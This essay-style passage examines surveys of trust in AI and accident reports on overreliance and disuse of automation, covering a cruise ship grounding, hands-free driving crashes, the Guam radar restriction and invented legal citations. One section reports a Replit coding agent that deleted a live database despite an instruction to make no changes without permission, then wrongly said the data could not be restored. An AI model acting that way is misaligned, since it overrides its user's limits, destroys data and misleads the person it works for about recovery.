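Stack Overflow then announced that the share of developers with some trust in AI's output had leapt from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. (It had earlier given the 2025 figure as 29%.) But it had changed the answers again. The 87% consists of these groups:

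| When or where they trust the output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

Someone who verifies every output hardly needs to trust it, at least on Lee and See's definition, because checking removes most of the uncertainty. Without the 48%, the total is 39%, which is still not comparable with the 31%. Overall favourability is probably a safer guide to the trend. It was 72% in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026, which suggests that developers' opinion has stopped falling but has not recovered.

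### Why people use AI they say they do not trust

The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that 66% of people in the Melbourne study used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone who trusted AI also used it regularly, 20% of the sample used it regularly without being willing to trust it, and the figure could be as high as 54%. Not all of these people were taking a risk, since someone who uses AI to write birthday rhymes has little need to trust it.

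Trust that varies by task explains more of the pattern, because people can use AI often for some tasks and still say they don't trust it. Half of Stack Overflow's respondents trusted AI's output only if they could easily check it, and few trusted it with important decisions. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Mistakes are easier to spot in familiar code, while those in live systems can reach customers at once.

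Pressure from employers is harder to establish. Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. But managers can support AI without pressuring employees to use it, and they may be most supportive where AI is most useful. Rainie and Anderson also found that 49% of non-working adults use an LLM every week, which pressure from employers can't explain.

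Many employees find AI helpful. Gallup reports that 65% of employees in organisations with AI say it has improved their productivity. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing.

Experience may lower trust by exposing errors, as it did for people who watched a statistical model make forecasts in Dietvorst's experiments. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, developers' most common frustration was AI output that was almost right, cited by 45%. Two thirds said they were spending more time fixing such code. But daily users in 2026 were more favourable to AI than respondents as a whole (71% against 62%). This suggests that experience doesn't mainly put people off, although those it did put off may have stopped using AI every day. Surveys that question different people each year can't rule that out.

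Average trust could also fall without anyone changing their mind, if newer users of AI are more sceptical than earlier ones. Stack Overflow's surveys allow a rough test. They put use of AI at 62% of developers in 2024 and 79% in 2025. If the trust figures describe only users, about 25 of every 100 developers used AI and trusted it in 2024 (40% of 62). If all 25 kept their trust and none of the 17 newcomers had any, trust among users would have fallen to 31%, still above the reported 29%. If a more plausible one in five newcomers trusted AI, it would have fallen only to 36%. Newcomers might therefore explain a good part of the decline, but some existing users probably changed their minds as well.

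General attitudes can also worsen for reasons unrelated to how well a chatbot works. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults in October. Expectations that AI would harm the environment and schools rose sharply, driven particularly by young adults. A student who worries about data centres may think worse of AI each year even as her chatbot's answers improve. This is perhaps the strongest reason not to treat such polls as measures of trust in an aid.

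### When people say they do not check

In the Melbourne study, 66% of people said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures count people rather than decisions, so they don't measure how often people over-rely on AI. Suppose 100 workers each receive 50 AI answers a week, and 34 of them check every answer. The survey result would be 66% whether the other 66 each left one answer unchecked or never checked any, but the share of answers left unchecked would be 1.3% in the first case and 66% in the second.

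People may also overstate how careless they are. A programmer who runs the AI's code and sees that it works, but doesn't read it line by line, may say that she did not evaluate it. Others may be thinking of trivial requests that weren't worth checking.

People may also under-report, because few like to admit carelessness, especially if they have broken their employer's rules. Almost half of workers admitted to using AI inappropriately, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. People also can't report what they never noticed. Someone who acts on an AI summary above her search results may not remember using AI, let alone failing to check it.

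The wording of a question can push answers either way. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a research programme on software teams, includes a question about how much effort people put into "critically evaluating an AI's response for accuracy". Most professionals know what a good answer would be. A question about how often they had skipped a check in the past week would be less flattering, and its answers would be easier to compare with logs.

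In Rainie and Anderson's survey of LLM users, 39% said they were becoming overly dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% said they at least sometimes felt lazy or felt they were cutting corners. These self-assessments are good evidence that many users are uneasy about their habits but poor evidence of overreliance, because a conscientious person may feel lazy after copying something correct, while someone who copies errors without noticing may feel fine.

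### Differences between countries

Melbourne Business School reports that trust in AI is highest in emerging economies. Of the 47 countries surveyed, Australia had the smallest share of people who think the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, at 30%. Developers show a similar pattern. Among the ten countries with the most respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, trust in AI tools was highest in India (56%), followed by Ukraine (41%), and was 31% in Italy.

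Some of these gaps may come from how people use rating scales. Suppose a survey counts anyone who answers 5 or more out of 7 as trusting, and one country's answers are spread evenly over 3, 4, 5 and 6. Half of its people count as trusting. If people in another country hold the same opinions but habitually answer one point higher, three quarters of them count. The Melbourne and Stack Overflow surveys found high trust in the same places, but both rely on self-reports, so the same habit could affect both.

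Researchers can detect people who agree with every statement by including some that express distrust. They can also ask people in every country to rate the same described system, such as a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong, and use those ratings to adjust their other ratings.

Translation causes a different problem. French *confiance*, for example, covers both "trust" and "confidence", so a French respondent may be thinking about whether a system works while an English respondent is thinking about whether its makers mean well. Careful translators can reduce such differences but can't always find an exact equivalent.

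Samples differ too. Where many people lack internet access, an online survey mostly reaches richer, younger and better-educated people, who may be keener on AI than their neighbours. Comparing only developers removes some of this difference, though Stack Overflow's respondents are still self-selected.

The gaps may also be partly real. Someone who lives hours from the nearest doctor has more to gain from a medical chatbot than someone who lives near a clinic, and could reasonably be more willing to rely on it. To separate such differences from differences in how people answer surveys, researchers could give people in several countries the same questions and advice, and record how often they follow correct and incorrect advice.

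## Accident and incident reports

An accident report covers a few people on one occasion, but in more detail than a survey of thousands. Investigators can spend years on it, using recorders, wreckage and testimony. They can often establish what a machine did and how its users responded, but they usually have to infer how much those users trusted it.

### A cruise ship with a loose cable

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran aground near Nantucket Island. The weather was clear, and the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

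The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot steered by these estimates, so it no longer corrected for wind and current. Over the next 33 hours, the ship drifted off course at about half a mile an hour.

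The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen behind the main console. The autopilot had a much louder alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed from its own dead-reckoning estimate by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now also dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass readings, so the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent.

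The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the faulty receiver. Someone had also left the depth alarm at 0 metres instead of the usual 3. At the correct setting, it might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding.

On the last evening, the officers missed several other signs:

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 pm | An object appeared on radar where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the shipping lane | He assumed it was that buoy without seeing it; it was probably another one, 15 miles away |
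| From 8:30 pm | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
| By 9:45 pm | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
| After 10:10 pm | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer did nothing |
| 10:25 pm | The ship ran aground | |

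The second officer said he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The chief officer said the displays had made it unnecessary to confirm the first buoy. These statements are fairly direct evidence of trust, but not all of the testimony is reliable. The chief officer also said he had compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, at 5 pm and 6 pm, and found the positions about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, it would already have been about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

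The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with inadequate training, deficiencies in the equipment and the second officer's failure to act. It was more cautious about why they relied on the GPS, saying they "may have believed" that three and a half years of good service made a second source unnecessary.

Lee and See summarize the accident in a single sentence, saying that the navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. That is accurate, but it leaves out the alarm that could not detect the fault and the company's rules, which required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but included no instruction to compare the two systems.

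### Two crashes with hands-free driving

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane and killed the stopped car's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph and killed both of their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked.

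Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily is also dangerous. The designers therefore accepted more misses to avoid false alarms. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit. A separate emergency braking system could respond at higher speeds, but Ford did not expect it to work reliably in conditions like these.

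A camera monitored the driver's eyes and triggered an alert after five seconds of looking away from the road, but a brief glance back reset the timer. If a half-second glance was enough, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for four seconds and back at the road for half a second without ever hearing an alert, while looking away for 89% of the journey. The camera also could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in front of it.

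The NTSB found that both drivers were distracted, the first probably by the navigation screen and the second probably by a phone, and that overreliance on the automation led to the distraction. The role of overreliance is harder to establish than the distraction itself, because people also look at screens in ordinary cars. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and going 27 mph over the limit, and either could contribute to a crash without any automation. Shepardson reported that Ford pointed out the impairment in its response.

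The field trial described earlier, in which drivers became less attentive over a month of using partial automation, makes the NTSB's explanation more plausible, but it cannot show what these two drivers would have done without BlueCruise.

### A warning switched off because of false alarms

A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) radar system at Guam warned air traffic controllers when an aircraft was too low. It gave so many unnecessary warnings that officials restricted it while they looked for a better solution. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the change took effect in February 1995. It limited warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, less than 4% of the area within 55 miles. An evaluation that July noted the restriction, but the next version of the software kept it.

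On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too low on its approach to Guam and crashed, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. The NTSB concluded that a restriction on the radar system had prevented it from giving a warning about 64 seconds before impact, which would have been long enough for controllers to alert the crew (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022).

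That finding assumes controllers would have acted promptly on the warning, which is uncertain if they had been hearing false ones every day. The aircraft also had its own warning system, which worked. The first officer called for the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain did not respond properly. The NTSB therefore gave the crew's failures as the probable cause and the FAA's restriction as a contributing factor.

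After the crash, the FAA adjusted the system and restored it, but it still gave an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day. If a controller needs 20 seconds to dismiss each one, the alarms take up about 37 hours a year. It is worth spending that time to prevent even a very rare crash, provided that controllers keep responding. The officials were right that the nuisance alarms were a problem, but their remedy also removed the true warnings.

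The Guam accident is a clear case of the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley blamed on false alarms, though the controllers on duty had not chosen to stop using the system.

Most disuse never leads to an investigation because its harm builds up slowly. The paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers are known from Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork, not from an accident report. Interviews like hers can reveal why people object to a machine, as with the boiler operator described earlier, but they are less useful for measuring the harm that results. A collection of accident reports will therefore overstate how common overreliance is relative to disuse.

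### Invented cases in court

In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. He testified that he had not realised it could make up cases. His testimony is unusually direct evidence of overtrust, although he had a strong reason to present his mistake as innocent.

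In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000, though he did not object to lawyers using AI in itself. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Castel found bad faith partly because the lawyers kept standing by the cases after the airline and the court questioned them. Overtrust may explain the first filing, but it does not explain well why they stood by the cases once they had reason to doubt them.

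Such cases have since become common. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about invented material in legal filings. Its total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). In the UK, Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

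The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But part of this decline may disappear as he finds more cases. He has recorded 1,390 cases for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter. The other 944 cases in the database are from earlier years, which is 232 more than the whole database contained last December. If he later finds a similar proportion of extra cases for the third quarter, its total will rise to about 500.

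Lawyers who file material invented by AI can face serious penalties. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a recent case involving invented police testimony. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay the people who exposed the false citations.

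These decisions are about whether people checked their filings and seldom establish how much anyone trusted the AI. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, who may use a chatbot because they have no better option. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, one of the three lawyers responsible had received the brief at the last minute and may have relied on his colleagues rather than on AI.

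### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. According to his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

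Lemkin had delegated a lot to the agent, but he did not fully trust it. He had already complained that it invented data and overwrote his code. He sensibly told it to stop making changes, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases. That measure protects users however much they trust the agent. Calling the incident overtrust would draw attention to Lemkin's judgement, although the agent's access to the database was easier to change. The evidence is weaker than in the NTSB cases because it comes from the user and the company, with no independent investigation.

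### Uneventful reliance and hindsight

Investigators study journeys that went wrong, and rarely have records of journeys on which people behaved the same way and arrived safely. Suppose 60% of drivers with hands-free systems spend long periods looking at a screen. About 60% of their crashes will then involve this behaviour even if it has no effect on safety. To show that it is dangerous, investigators would need to find it more often in crashes than on comparable uneventful journeys.

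The count of invented citations has the same limitation. If AI helped to write a million court filings, 2,334 bad ones would be about 0.23% of them, or 0.023% if it helped to write 10 million. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. His database counts only decisions that courts have issued, so it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, but it also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

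Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know it. An investigator who knows that the Royal Majesty was heading for a shoal can easily see the red lights as a clear warning, but the second officer saw them when three and a half years of experience suggested the GPS was right.

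In hindsight, ordinary reliance can look like overtrust. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) write in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers can often interpret a slow response to an automation failure as excess trust. But a driver may also respond slowly because the failure is hard to see, because she is tired, or because the car gives her only two seconds to react. Each of these causes would call for a different remedy.

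A fairer test is whether more checking would have been worthwhile given what people knew beforehand. If the Royal Majesty spent 20 hours a day at sea, and comparing the two navigation systems took one minute an hour, the checks would have taken about 430 hours over three and a half years and prevented a loss of $7 million. Even if the officers had expected such a failure only once in 350 years, each hour of checking would have saved about $160 on average, before counting the risk to life. By this standard the NTSB's criticism is fair, and it applies at least as much to the company, which could have required the comparison.

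### Whether complacency explains anything

Some researchers object to complacency as an explanation, even when investigators avoid hindsight. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms like this replace one label with another. If an investigator says that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it, he has restated the event without explaining it. He may also stop looking for other causes, such as an alarm that lasts one second.

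Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Even a person who divides her attention as well as possible will miss some failures, so before calling her complacent, researchers have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can measure monitoring separately from the accidents that poor monitoring is supposed to explain. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did so in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and could check each diagnosis against other readings. The researchers recorded how much of the information needed for each check participants looked at, including when the aid was right. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended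 to be among those who had checked least. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

This answers the charge of circularity, because the researchers could identify insufficient checking before it did any harm. It also shows that complacency can change with experience, as it did in the cockpit experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which the NTSB cited in its report on the Royal Majesty. But complacency in this sense is a measured shortfall in checking, which investigators still have to explain. A crew may check too little because they trust the machine, because they have too much else to do, or because nobody has taught them what to check.

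The critics' point therefore still applies to most accident reports, which have no such measurements. Cars could supply them more easily than ships could in 1995. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended that regulators require new cars with partial automation to record when the system is on and when it alerts the driver. If manufacturers also kept these records, along with gaze data, for a sample of uneventful journeys, investigators could compare a driver's attention before a crash with that of other drivers on the same kind of road.
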